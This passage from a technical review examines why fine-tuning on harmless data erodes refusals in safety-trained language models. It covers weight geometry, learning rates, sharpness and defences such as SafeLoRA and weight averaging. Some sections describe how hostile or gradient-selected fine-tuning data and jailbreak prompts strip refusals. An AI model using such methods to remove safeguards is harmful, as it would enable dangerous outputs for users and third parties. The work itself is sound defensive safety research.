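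Shrinking weights could explain part of the discrepancy. Noise of a fixed size disturbs small weights more than large ones, so the estimate rises when the weight norm falls. The norm can fall considerably over a long decay phase, but in 1,000 steps at SmolLM3's learning rate, the default weight decay would reduce it by at most 1%. The short test therefore could not have detected this part of the effect, though it should still have detected a rise like the one Cohen and colleagues saw immediately after cutting the learning rate.

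A larger controlled comparison supports the link between decay and sharpness. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters under several schedules, one of which kept the learning rate constant after the warmup. In the 1-billion-parameter models, sharpness, measured as the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, ended up two to three times as high with decay as without. The models were trained on the same text, so the schedule must be responsible. Falling norms could account for much of the increase under the schedules with a long, gradual decline, but probably for less of it under the one that decayed only at the end.

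Without learning-rate decay, the pretraining loss was higher than the best result with decay, by 0.071 in the smaller model and 0.127 in the larger one. But after fine-tuning, the models without decay scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher than the best alternative, averaged over tests of instruction following, knowledge and truthfulness. A difference of 0.3 points could easily be chance, but the models without decay also did better after mid-training and after pretraining on 2 trillion tokens. Yano and colleagues tried fine-tuning learning rates from 0.0000005 to 0.001 for every model, so differences in weight norm probably don't explain the result. Sharper models tended to do worse after fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.709), but the correlation comes from only seven pretraining runs.

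### Making models flatter on purpose

Watts and colleagues changed sharpness deliberately, mainly with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method for finding weights where the loss is low and stays low nearby. At each step, SAM first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there, then uses that gradient to update the original weights. This roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

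They pretrained models with 20 to 150 million parameters and fine-tuned them on five datasets of code, mathematics, instructions and music. The largest improvement they report came from a 60-million-parameter model pretrained on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned on code. Fine-tuning raised its pretraining loss by about 0.1 when it was pretrained with SAM and by 0.5 with AdamW, so the rise was 80% smaller with SAM. SAM models also forgot less than AdamW models with the same pretraining loss. This suggests that the improvement isn't only due to SAM slowing pretraining a little, which might make a model less fragile because it is less trained.

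Simpler changes to the learning rate also reduced forgetting. In the 60-million-parameter model, forgetting fell with every increase in the peak learning rate, up to ten times the value that gave the best base model. Shorter decay phases helped too. Decaying over the last 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but decaying over the last 5%, the shortest phase that Watts and colleagues tried, gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting. Both changes make the base model slightly worse.

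Using SAM only during the decay phase gave much of the benefit for about 10% more computation. Watts and colleagues tested this on OLMo-2-1B by repeating its mid-training on 50 billion tokens, once with the standard recipe and once with SAM. The SAM version began with a slightly lower average score (42.9 against 43.2). After fine-tuning it had forgotten less on three of four datasets:

| Fine-tuning data | Reduction in forgetting with SAM |
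|---|---|
| MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% |
| StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% |
| Tülu-3 (instructions) | 35% |
| MusicPile (music) | No improvement |

The SAM model also lost 40% less accuracy than the standard model when the researchers compressed the weights to 4 bits each. That figure depends heavily on one of the ten benchmarks, a test of grade-school mathematics on which the standard model's score fell by half. Without that benchmark, the advantage is about 17%, by the author's calculation.

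The failure on music data illustrates that curvature differs between directions and that the fine-tuning data determine the direction of the update. Kalra and colleagues computed updates for OLMo-2 7B from different mixtures of mathematics and general web text, then measured how large a step the model could take before its loss on other data rose. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, general text was about ten times as sensitive to the updates as the other tasks. Adding more general text to the mixture reduced that sensitivity. In actual training runs, a mixture with about 60% general text and a moderate learning rate improved mathematics while preserving general knowledge. A mixture of mostly mathematics with a high learning rate gave the best mathematics scores but damaged general knowledge.

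### Why the learning-rate sweep matters

A higher peak learning rate leaves a model with larger weights, so smaller turns could also have caused these improvements. Watts and colleagues' main comparison largely rules this out. They fine-tuned every small model at many learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.01, and measured the least each model forgot while reaching a given loss on the new task.

A wide enough learning-rate sweep largely cancels the effect of the norm, so if one model still has a better trade-off between learning and forgetting, the cause is probably something other than the norm. Han and colleagues swept only a sixfold range, but this sweep covers a 10,000-fold range.

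One cannot tell from a sweep alone whether the flatter model suffers less damage per turn or learns the task with a smaller turn. Watts and colleagues therefore measured the curvature $\kappa$ along the fine-tuning path. It was lower for models trained with SAM and for those with higher peak learning rates, and they conclude that SAM helps by flattening the model rather than by shortening the path.

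This measurement is less convincing for the peak learning rate, because $\kappa$ also falls when the norm grows. At equilibrium, a tenfold higher learning rate makes the norm about 3.2 times as large, which by itself would divide $\kappa$ by ten. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran a separate test in which they added random noise to each layer in proportion to its norm, so that all the models turned by the same angle. Models with higher peak rates, shorter decay phases or SAM still lost less. This is the best evidence so far that pretraining can change how much damage a given turn does.

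### Two opposite effects of weight decay

The angular step size at the end of pretraining can affect the loss curvature during fine-tuning, even though the step size itself does not carry over. Weight decay therefore has two opposing effects. It shrinks the weight norm, so each fine-tuning step turns the weights further. It also makes the angular steps of pretraining larger, which should keep the weights out of sharp regions and reduce the damage from a turn of a given size.

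*Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers* supports the second effect with a proof and experiments, though only for plain gradient descent and without testing language models. When gradients become small, weight decay shrinks the weights and the effective learning rate rises until training reaches the edge of stability, after which the weights drift towards lower spherical sharpness. In a small image classifier, spherical sharpness kept falling long after the network had learned its training images perfectly, and accuracy on new images rose from 69.1% to 72.0%. The effect disappeared without weight decay or normalization layers.

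Other pretraining choices do not involve the same conflict:

| Change in pretraining | Turn per fine-tuning step, at a fixed learning rate | Expected damage for a given turn |
|---|---|---|
| More weight decay | Larger, because the norm is smaller | Smaller |
| Higher peak learning rate | Smaller, because the norm is larger | Smaller |
| Longer learning-rate decay | Larger, because the norm shrinks | Larger |
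| Lower final learning rate with Hyperball | Unchanged, because the norm is fixed | Larger |

A rough calculation by the author suggests that raising weight decay increases forgetting if the fine-tuning learning rate stays fixed. With ten times the weight decay, a fine-tuning step turns the weights about 3.2 times as far. This alone would multiply forgetting by ten, because forgetting depends on the square of the turn. If sharpness sits at the limit for Adam, the larger angular steps should also reduce spherical curvature by a factor of about 3.2, so forgetting would be about 3.2 times as high overall. If the fine-tuner instead lowered the learning rate so that the weights turned only as far as they did with the original weight decay, forgetting would be about a third of its original level.

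This calculation assumes that gradients at norm one keep the same size, that curvature falls equally in all directions and that the difference survives the final decay of the learning rate. Any of these assumptions could be wrong, but the calculation shows how the same high-decay model could look fragile in one experiment and robust in another. Han and colleagues' mixed results on forgetting are compatible with two competing effects.

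If both effects also apply to refusals, models trained with high weight decay should lose more refusals than models trained with low weight decay when fine-tuned at the same learning rate, but fewer when their weights rotate by the same angle.

### From general abilities to refusals

These pretraining studies tested how well models predicted general text or answered benchmark questions. None measured refusals, which a model can lose while keeping those abilities. The loss on refusals may also have quite different curvature from the loss on general text.

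Safety training also comes between pretraining and a customer's fine-tuning. If it moves the weights only slightly, as preference training does, the flatness from pretraining may survive. This is less certain with supervised fine-tuning, which can move the weights much further. Safety training also uses a low learning rate. At 0.00001, the limit on sharpness is 30 times as high as at a typical pretraining rate of 0.0003, so safety training could leave refusals in a very sharp region. It is unclear whether it does, because a short run may end long before sharpness reaches the limit.

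The closest evidence on refusals comes from changing the fine-tuning method. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested LoRA and a variant of SAM that adjusts for the scale of the weights. Both reduced the early loss of safety behaviour on small harmless datasets, but with 5,000 examples they helped less and general knowledge also declined. The forgetting formula would predict this, since a flatter region reduces the damage for a given distance but more training increases the distance. However, the experiment did not vary the flatness of the starting model, and LoRA also restricts how the weights can move.

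During safety training, the method in *Antibody* (2026) keeps the loss on harmful answers high, so the model continues to refuse, and also makes that loss flat around the current weights. Harmful examples then have less influence on later fine-tuning. Watts and colleagues instead flattened the loss on general text, which would not necessarily have this effect.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) comes closer to the missing experiment. The researchers pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models and varied when safety data was introduced, but not the learning-rate schedule. They tested safety after pretraining, after instruction tuning and after fine-tuning on harmless data. A study could use the same three tests while keeping the data fixed and changing only the length of the decay.

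The method from Kalra and colleagues could provide a first check that takes less compute. A researcher could give the same safety training to two checkpoints, one from before the learning-rate decay and one from after it. They could then compute an ordinary fine-tuning update for each and find how large it must be before the loss on refusals rises. If a much smaller rotation of the weights raised this loss in the later checkpoint, learning-rate decay would be a plausible cause of fragile refusals.

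Even if flatter pretraining protected refusals from careless fine-tuning, it might not protect them from attack. An attacker wants to remove the refusals and keep the model's general abilities. If those abilities are less sensitive to changes in the weights, the attacker can rotate the weights further before the model becomes useless.

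## Step size in ordinary fine-tuning and the loss of refusals

The last link in the geometric explanation is simple to test because the fine-tuner chooses the learning rate. Researchers can fine-tune copies of the same safety-trained model on harmless data with larger and smaller steps, then count how often each copy still refuses. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct version of this test so far in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, and concluded that poor training settings often cause the damage that earlier work blamed on fine-tuning itself.

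Their runs also indicate what a different weight norm would do. They used AdamW without weight decay, so dividing the learning rate by five has exactly the same effect on scale-invariant matrices as multiplying their norm by five. An equilibrium norm five times as large would require 25 times less weight decay in pretraining. The experiments therefore cover about as wide a range of angular steps as any plausible change in pretraining could produce.

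### What Kim and colleagues varied

Most of the runs fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, which has about 14,400 instructions in the version used. A second set used Llama-3.2-1B.

| Setting | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00001, 0.00002, 0.00005 | 0.00000002, 0.0000002, 0.0000005, 0.000002 |
| Batch size | 16, 64, 256 | 16, 32 |
| Gradient accumulation steps | 1, 5, 10, 20 | 1, 5, 10, 20 |

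Gradient accumulation adds up the gradients from several batches before making one update, so ten accumulation steps act like a batch ten times as large. Models learn more slowly with gentler settings, so Kim and colleagues trained those runs for more epochs.

The safety test used 520 harmful requests. An answer counted as safe if it contained any phrase from a fixed list that included "I cannot" and "illegal". GPT-4o also rated the answers from 1 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). The test of task performance was MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions on which GPT-4o scores a model from 1 to 10.

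Lower learning rates, larger batches and more gradient accumulation all reduced the share of unsafe answers, while MT-Bench scores stayed similar. The table compares the default settings for Llama-2-7B-Chat with the best settings found and with a weight-averaging method described below.

| Data | Method | Unsafe answers (phrase list) | GPT-4o harm score | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Default settings | 15.96% | 1.59 | 4.46 |
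| Dolly | Best settings | 4.62% | 1.34 | 4.89 |
| Dolly | Weight averaging | 2.70% | 1.02 | 4.33 |
| Alpaca | Default settings | 18.46% | 1.63 | 4.98 |
| Alpaca | Best settings | 8.08% | 1.34 | 4.67 |
| Alpaca | Weight averaging | 3.08% | 1.05 | 5.38 |

The paper's main result is the fall from 16% to about 5% on Dolly, a 71% reduction as measured by the phrase list. In GPT-4o's ratings, the amount by which the harm score exceeds its minimum of 1 fell by 43%. The two measures are closer on Alpaca, with reductions of 56% by the phrase list and 46% by GPT-4o's ratings.

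Better settings helped other models too. They cut the share of unsafe answers after fine-tuning on Dolly from 63% to 13% in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 49% to 18% in a Phi-3 model of similar size. They helped much less on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, where Llama-2's share of unsafe answers fell from 58% to 49%.

### Does distance explain the loss?

A lower learning rate shortens every step, while a larger batch reduces the number of steps and leaves the length of each AdamW step roughly unchanged. One epoch on Dolly takes about 900 updates with batches of 16 and about 56 with batches of 256. If the updates point in random directions, the large-batch run ends a quarter as far from its starting point. Both results could therefore follow from one rule, that a model loses more safety the farther its weights move.

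Kim and colleagues found that, across their runs, models whose weights had moved further from the original tended to give more unsafe answers. But they did not match runs by distance, so we can't tell from this correlation whether moving the same distance reduces safety by the same amount. They also did not measure angles.

One of their side experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of distance. They averaged the fine-tuned weights with the original ones in various proportions. An equal mix halves the distance from the original weights without changing the direction, and it apparently brought the unsafe share below 3% while MT-Bench scores stayed fairly steady. So distance seems to matter in a given direction.

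Enough random noise can also remove refusals. When Kim and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.004 to every weight, the model's safety disappeared, while its MT-Bench score declined slowly. That much noise would turn the matrix of norm 159 in the earlier worked example by about 6 degrees. This roughly agrees with Peng and colleagues, who found a safety basin at least a few degrees wide.

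Runs on different data are a problem for a distance rule. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2 on ORCA, a collection of instructions from Microsoft Research, using samples about as large as Dolly and Alpaca. The shares of unsafe responses were 0.0% and 0.19%, against 15.96% for Dolly and 18.46% for Alpaca. The ORCA models' MT-Bench scores were at least as high as the others'. A similar number of AdamW steps at the same learning rate should move the weights a broadly similar distance, unless ORCA's gradients were much less consistent. The researchers found that ORCA resembled a public safety dataset more than the others did, but the similarity was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they doubt that it fully explains the result.

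The effect of training length doesn't fit a simple distance rule either. At a learning rate of 0.00005, the unsafe share stayed high however long training went on. At 0.00002, it fell from 15.56% to 8.56% with more epochs. Longer training normally moves the weights further from their starting point, so at the lower rate the model seems to have become safer as it moved away.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* contains an even sharper mismatch. Its researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Alpaca for five epochs at a learning rate of 0.00005, using either 100 or 5,000 examples:

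| | Before fine-tuning | 100 examples (25 updates) | 5,000 examples (1,250 updates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |

Fifty times as many updates did not weaken refusals further, but they lowered general-knowledge accuracy to nearly 25%, the score expected from guessing. A model that has forgotten so much may also be worse at giving harmful answers, which would hide some of the loss of refusals. Still, the loss of general knowledge seems to depend much more on how far the weights move than the loss of refusals does.

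A few safety examples also restored refusals. Ten reduced the unsafe share to zero after the 100-example run, and fifty were enough after the 5,000-example run. In two versions of the Llama model with extra safety training, MMLU rose by only 0.5 and 2.1 points when refusals returned after the longer run, so these models were evidently refusing again while their weights were still far from the original ones.

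The loss of refusals also depends on which weights move. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B while freezing some of the weights most relevant to safety. They tested it with direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak prompt. Freezing a tenth of the weights lowered the average attack success rate from 53.8% to 34.0%. If all weights would otherwise have moved equally far, this shortened the total movement by only about 5%. Freezing half of the weights lowered the rate to 18.4%. The researchers then re-expressed each matrix in coordinates based on the model's internal signals during refusals. Freezing a tenth of these coordinates lowered the rate to 14.7%, a larger reduction than from freezing half of the original weights.

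Smaller steps usually preserve more refusals when the model and dataset stay the same. But the distance the weights move is a poor predictor of how many refusals are lost across different datasets, as the Llama-2 runs from 2023 suggested.

The reason step size matters is less clear, given that distance predicts so little. Rofin and colleagues found that large steps disturb a model's internal signals more than small steps do for the same progress, which suggests one explanation. A few large early steps may remove the refusals before the model has learned much, whereas small steps let training correct itself as it goes. The different effects of extra epochs at the two learning rates fit this explanation, but nobody has tested it on refusals.

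### Averaging the weights during fine-tuning

Searching for good settings takes many runs, so Kim and colleagues also propose a method that works with fixed ones. It keeps an exponential moving average of the weights, a running mean in which older values count for less and less. If $\theta_t$ is the model's weights after step $t$ and $\mu$ is the share kept from the old average, the new average is

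$$\bar\theta_t = \mu\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\mu)\,\theta_t$$

The average starts at the original weights $\theta_0$. Applying the formula repeatedly gives

$$\bar\theta_t = \mu^t\theta_0 + (1-\mu)\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu^{t-s}\theta_s$$

so the original weights always keep a share of $\mu^t$. When $\mu$ is close to one, this holds the average near the start. With $\mu = 0.999$, the original weights would still make up about 41% of the average after 900 steps. The average also smooths out movements that later steps reverse.

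Kim and colleagues used a $\mu$ of 0.1 or 0.25 (the paper gives both values for what seems to be the same run). At 0.25, the original weights make up less than a millionth of the average after ten steps. If the weights move steadily in one direction, the average is only a third of a step behind them. By the formula as printed, the averaged model should be almost identical to the ordinary one, and it's hard to see how averaging could reduce unsafe answers from 15.96% to 2.70%.

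One possible explanation is that the method as implemented mixes the *original* weights back in at every step and continues training from the mixture. This is the author's inference, not something the paper describes. Each step would then add a movement of some length $s$ and shrink the total displacement by a factor of $1-\mu$. The two effects balance at a displacement of

$$\frac{1-\mu}{\mu}\,s$$

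which is three steps' worth at $\mu = 0.25$ and 99 at $\mu = 0.01$. It would work like weight decay, except that it would pull the weights towards the safety-trained model instead of towards zero.

That reading fits the paper's results at different settings. The unsafe share was 10.19% at $\mu = 0.01$, 2.70% at 0.25 and 0.0% at 0.4, where the MT-Bench score dropped to 3.29. Applying the average only every fifth or tenth step raised the unsafe share to about 12%.

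Kim and colleagues also tried a more conventional way of limiting movement, adding a loss term that penalizes large parameter changes, but it helped much less. The unsafe share fell only from 15.96% to 14.42% on Dolly and did not fall on Alpaca, while MT-Bench scores fell on both. The penalty may have been too weak to limit how far the weights moved. If it did limit their movement, the result is further evidence against a distance rule.

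### Does gentler training just teach less?

An objection to all the results for gentle settings is that the model may have kept its refusals only because it barely changed, in which case it would also have learned very little. Kim and colleagues anticipated this, so they trained the slower runs for longer and compared MT-Bench scores as well as safety.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because MT-Bench tests instruction following, which these chat models could already do before fine-tuning. A run that teaches a model nothing could therefore still score well. At one of the learning rates for Llama-3.2-1B, 0.00000002, an epoch of 900 updates can move a weight by only about 0.00002, less than a thousandth of a typical weight's size. If such a run scores as well as the others, the score is poor evidence of what the model learned from Dolly. The scores are also noisy. The paper lists the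 default Dolly run at 4.46 in one table and 3.88 in another.

The same doubt applies to weight averaging. It raised Llama-2's score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, from 32.6 to 49.4, but this might only be because the model stayed closer to its original state.

The best settings also appear to have a drawback. On harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, they scored 5 to 9 points lower than the default in all three models. Weight averaging lost about a point or less in Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 and 4 points in Phi-3.

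A fairer test uses a task that the original model does badly. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) fine-tuned two 3-billion-parameter models, one from the Qwen2.5 family and one from Llama 3.2, on synthetic mathematics, medical calculations and following precise instructions. Standard fine-tuning produced the best task performance but badly damaged general abilities, more than the other methods did. Training towards a moving anchor, which limits how far the model's predictions can drift at a time, preserved more general ability than a low learning rate did at comparable task performance. So some of the damage can be avoided without giving up the learning. The tests did not cover refusals.

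A low learning rate can even do more damage. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* is a useful counterexample here because it measured both what the model learned and what it lost. In this 2026 work, *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model without safety training, to write out its reasoning:

| Training | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
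|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 64.2% |
| Learning rate 0.00005, 1 epoch | 44.3% | 54.3% |
| Learning rate 0.00001, 1 epoch | 28.7% | 40.5% |
| Learning rate 0.00001, 2 epochs | 39.0% | 41.6% |

The gentler runs learned less mathematics and lost more of the ability to follow instructions. Perhaps a model performs worst partway through learning a new style of answer, when it has lost its old habits and the new ones are not yet reliable. If refusals follow the same pattern, stopping early at a low learning rate could damage them more than completing the training would.

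### Where the 2026 comparison disagrees

Vishnubhotla and colleagues designed their study around this problem. Four of their five datasets have answers that a program can check, so they could choose the most accurate version of each model and then measure its safety. They kept the learning rate at 0.0002 and varied the rank of the LoRA adapters and which layers the adapters modified. The study therefore tests the claim that ordinary settings are dangerous, but it doesn't directly test the effect of step size.

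Accuracy was generally highest after the last epoch, by which time safety had largely recovered from its early dip. So a practitioner who trained until the task worked would usually have ended up with a model about as safe as the original. LoRA probably explains part of the disagreement with Kim and colleagues, whose own LoRA run on Dolly produced only 3.72% unsafe answers, fewer than full fine-tuning at its best settings. In both studies, training for more epochs could restore safety.

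The measured change in safety also depends on the benchmark and on what is being judged. Vishnubhotla and colleagues put 1,840 unsafe questions from several benchmarks to each model. After training on grade-school mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter Llama's harmfulness rate fell well below its original level on one benchmark and rose above it on another. They also judged harmfulness and compliance separately. Compliance was generally more common, because models often gave a harmless answer instead of refusing. A phrase list like the one used for the 16% result would count many of those harmless answers as unsafe.

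The study also tested SafeLoRA, which changes the direction of an update as well as its size. SafeLoRA subtracts the weights of a pretrained model from those of its safety-trained version and treats the difference as defining the region of weight space related to safety. After fine-tuning, it compares each layer's update with that region. If the match is poor, it projects the update onto the region, keeping only the part that lies within it. The reasoning resembles that of *AsFT*, which found that changes along this difference preserved safety, while changes at right angles to it quickly made the model less safe.

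In the table, each cell gives accuracy on the task, then the share of harmful answers.

| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | SafeLoRA, most accurate version | SafeLoRA, safest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, mathematics | 45.9%, 5.1% | 68.5%, 6.9% | 67.8%, 3.2% | 49.7%, 2.5% |
| Llama 8B, science | 48.1%, 5.1% | 74.1%, 3.6% | 69.9%, 6.7% | 67.7%, 3.3% |
| Qwen 8B, mathematics | 44.4%, 6.8% | 76.8%, 7.0% | 81.6%, 5.9% | 71.0%, 5.1% |
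| Qwen 8B, science | 23.7%, 6.8% | 77.7%, 5.7% | 75.9%, 9.7% | 67.8%, 6.6% |

In the first row, the safest version of the Llama model had lost most of what it learned about mathematics, which fits the objection about learning. But the most accurate version kept nearly all of it and still gave less than half as many harmful answers as the LoRA model. In science, though, the most accurate SafeLoRA versions of both models were less safe than ordinary LoRA.

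SafeLoRA's projection normally shortens the update, so some of its benefit could come from moving the weights less. The evidence for the geometric explanation lacks a control for this, which would be an ordinary LoRA update scaled down to the same length as SafeLoRA's. If the scaled-down update preserved refusals equally well at the same accuracy, the direction of SafeLoRA's update would not be needed to explain the benefit.

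Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe a second method, SaLoRA, but do not run it. SaLoRA is designed to keep the model's internal signals on safety prompts unchanged during fine-tuning. Its original tests used different layers, learning rates, harmful questions and judges from SafeLoRA's, so the published results for the two methods can't be compared directly.

### Whom gentler settings protect

These methods suit a fine-tuner who wants the model to stay safe. Companies that fine-tune a safety-trained model and offer it as a service have good reason to want this, because they remain responsible for its harmful outputs, as *Q-realign* (2026) points out. A sensible start is a modest learning rate and a fairly large batch, with enough epochs to learn the task. Fine-tuners should measure refusals and task accuracy at several points during training, use more than one safety benchmark, and read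 some of the answers.

Kim and colleagues tested one hostile dataset, ten examples designed to make the model obedient. It raised the unsafe share to 45.77% at the default settings and left it at 0.0% with either better settings or weight averaging. These measures don't constrain an attacker who holds the weights, because the attacker can ignore them. A fine-tuning service could impose them on every customer, but it would still have to show that they work against larger hostile datasets and longer runs, since there is very little to learn from ten examples in a gentle training run.

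## Direction and curvature: the alignment collapse analysis

Fine-tuning runs that move a model's weights about equally far can leave it safe or unsafe, depending on the data. The main rival to the step-size explanation is that direction matters more than distance. On this view, refusals depend on a few directions in weight space, and fine-tuning does harm to the extent that it moves the weights along them. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) formulate this idea mathematically and argue that fine-tuning on harmless data can start in a safe direction and then curve into a dangerous one. (Max Springer, who led this work, is not the Springer of the overtraining study.)

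### Why random changes should be harmless

Springer, Lee and colleagues measure safety by the average log-probability that a model gives to the answers its developer wants, such as refusals. The safety loss is how far this number falls during fine-tuning. They assume that the starting model is already perfect by this measure, so for a small change $\Delta$ to the weights

$$\text{safety loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top F\Delta$$

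This is the forgetting formula with the Fisher information matrix $F$ in place of the Hessian. $F$ measures how much a small weight change in each direction alters the model's predicted probabilities.

Suppose refusals depend on 100 directions in a model with a billion weights. On average, a random change has one ten-millionth of its squared length in those directions, so it should barely weaken refusals. But fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens them a lot, so its updates either point partly into the sensitive directions from the start or turn towards them later.

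### The Alignment Instability Condition

The second possibility is the subject of the paper's main theorem. Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights and $H$ the Hessian of that loss. Let $P$ be the projection that keeps only the part of a movement lying in the $d$ most sensitive directions. A model satisfies the Alignment Instability Condition if all of the following hold:

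1. Low-rank sensitivity: the curvature of the safety loss is at least $\lambda$ in each of the $d$ sensitive directions, and the curvatures in all other directions add up to no more than a small number $\varepsilon$. (Here $\lambda$ has nothing to do with weight decay.)
2. Initial orthogonality: $\|Pg\| \le \varepsilon$, so the first update is almost at right angles to the sensitive directions.
3. Curvature coupling: $\|F^{1/2}PHg\| \ge \gamma$ for some positive $\gamma$. The vector $Hg$ describes how the gradient changes as the weights move along it, and some of that change must lie in the sensitive directions.

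If the weights follow the gradient continuously for a time $t$, their movement is approximately

$$\theta(t)-\theta(0) \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg$$

The first term describes a straight path that avoids the sensitive directions. The second describes the path's bend away from that line, which is negligible at first but grows with the square of training time.

An example with two weights, $x$ and $y$, makes this concrete (the example is the author's, not the paper's). Both weights start at zero, and safety depends only on $y$, with a loss of $\tfrac12\lambda y^2$. Let the fine-tuning loss be $-ax+bxy$. Its gradient at the start is $(-a, 0)$, so training at first changes only $x$. But the gradient for $y$ is $bx$, which grows as $x$ grows. After a short time $t$, $x$ is about $at$ and $y$ is about $-\tfrac12abt^2$, so the safety loss is

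$$\tfrac12\lambda\left(\tfrac12abt^2\right)^2 = \tfrac18\lambda a^2b^2t^4$$

Under the paper's quartic law, doubling the training time $t$ makes the safety loss sixteen times as large. If the first update already points partly into the sensitive directions, however, movement along them grows in proportion to $t$ and the safety loss in proportion to $t^2$, so doubling $t$ only quadruples the loss.

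In plain gradient descent, $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps, so step size matters more under the quartic law than under a square law. For example, ten times the weight decay in pretraining makes the same fine-tuning run turn the weights 3.2 times as far. That would multiply the safety loss by about 100 under a quartic law and by 10 under a square law. Direction explains why datasets differ, but step size can still explain much of the difference between two runs on the same data.

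### Gaps in the proof

Springer, Lee and colleagues call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable", but their theorem applies only to models that satisfy all three of its conditions. The third condition is that the fine-tuning path starts to bend towards the sensitive directions. The theorem therefore shows how quickly such a bend damages safety, but not whether real fine-tuning paths bend this way.

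The derivation also leaves a gap. The error in the quadratic formula for safety loss can grow like the cube of the distance moved, and so like $t^3$. For small $t$, $t^3$ is larger than $t^4$, so the error could cancel the growth that the law is supposed to guarantee. The proof doesn't address this. The problem doesn't arise in the two-weight example, where the safety loss is exactly quadratic, but the law would need some further condition to hold for a language model. A smaller mistake is that the main text gives the growth as $\lambda\gamma^2t^4$, which counts the curvature twice, because $\gamma$ already includes it. The proof in the appendix ends with $\gamma^2t^4$.

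The sensitive directions can rotate during training. Another result in the appendix covers this case, but only when the coupling is strong enough to outweigh the rotation. The theorem describes gradient descent in continuous time, whereas developers usually fine-tune with AdamW, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight and so follows a different path.

### What the experiments tested

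Springer, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, six of which had 100 examples each. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives the average scores after full fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SAMSum (summaries of dialogues) | 2.15 | 1.77 |
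| Alpaca, random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| Alpaca, selected examples | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Harmful requests with answers | 3.98 | 4.51 |

The selected Alpaca examples look harmless, but earlier researchers had picked them because their gradients in Llama-2-7B-Chat resembled those of harmful examples.

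These scores are hard to explain by how far the weights moved. Each 100-example run took about 25 updates, at the same learning rate for a given model, so the weights probably moved roughly similar distances. Yet the Llama scores range from 1.38 to 4.51, and the selected Alpaca examples did far more harm than the random ones. That difference disappears with LoRA, where the Llama model scored 1.18 after the selected examples and 1.31 after the random ones. *When Safety Routing Breaks* also found that random subsets of harmless data broke safety about as badly as subsets chosen for the most or least conflict with safety. Selecting examples by their gradients can therefore increase the damage, but the damage can also occur without it.

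The LoRA runs also contradict the claim that all fine-tuning makes a model more harmful. The Llama model scored 1.10 after training on dialogue summaries or mathematics, compared with 1.11 before training.

To test the role of direction, the researchers computed an "overlap score" for each run. They compressed the weight change into a shorter vector $v$ and calculated $v^\top Fv$, with $F$ estimated from the original model's gradients on safe answers. In full fine-tuning, the score generally separated the harmful datasets from the harmless ones. It failed to track harm in the LoRA runs, and it also failed for the selected Alpaca examples. A warning would be most useful for these examples, because nobody could spot the danger by reading them.

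Even where it works, the overlap score depends on both the direction and the distance the weights moved. Moving twice as far in the same direction quadruples the score, so a high score may only mean that the weights moved far. Dividing the score by the squared length of $v$ would remove this ambiguity.

The evidence for low-rank sensitivity is better, though weaker than it looks in the plots. In every module, a few directions accounted for most of the estimated curvature, but some concentration was certain because an estimate from 100 examples can show curvature in at most 100 directions. *When Safety Routing Breaks* avoids this problem by comparing refusals with science questions, using 100 examples of each. Among the 64 largest curvatures in each module, the top one made up 49% of the total for refusals and 27% for science.

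Springer, Lee and colleagues did not measure the coupling $\gamma$, which they say takes too much computation, or the growth of safety loss over time. A simpler test would be to save the weights every few steps and compute what share of the squared movement lies in the sensitive directions. If the path starts at right angles to those directions and bends toward them, this share should start near zero and grow with the square of the training time. If the share is already substantial after the first step, bending is not needed to explain the damage.

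### Does safety training leave a sharp region?

Measurements in *When Safety Routing Breaks* do not fit the theory's claim that refusals lie in a region where the safety loss curves steeply. Safety training lowered the largest curvature for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised it 11.2-fold in the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning disrupts a late stage of the computation, where the model turns its recognition of a harmful request into a refusal.

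These changes in curvature could be a symptom of the damage rather than its cause. The curvature estimate averages the squared gradients of the log-probability of refusals. Those gradients are small when a model refuses confidently and large when it no longer does. We would therefore expect the estimate to fall after safety training and rise after the refusals have gone, even if curvature did not cause the damage. To show that the sharpening comes first, researchers would have to measure it before the refusal rate starts to drop.

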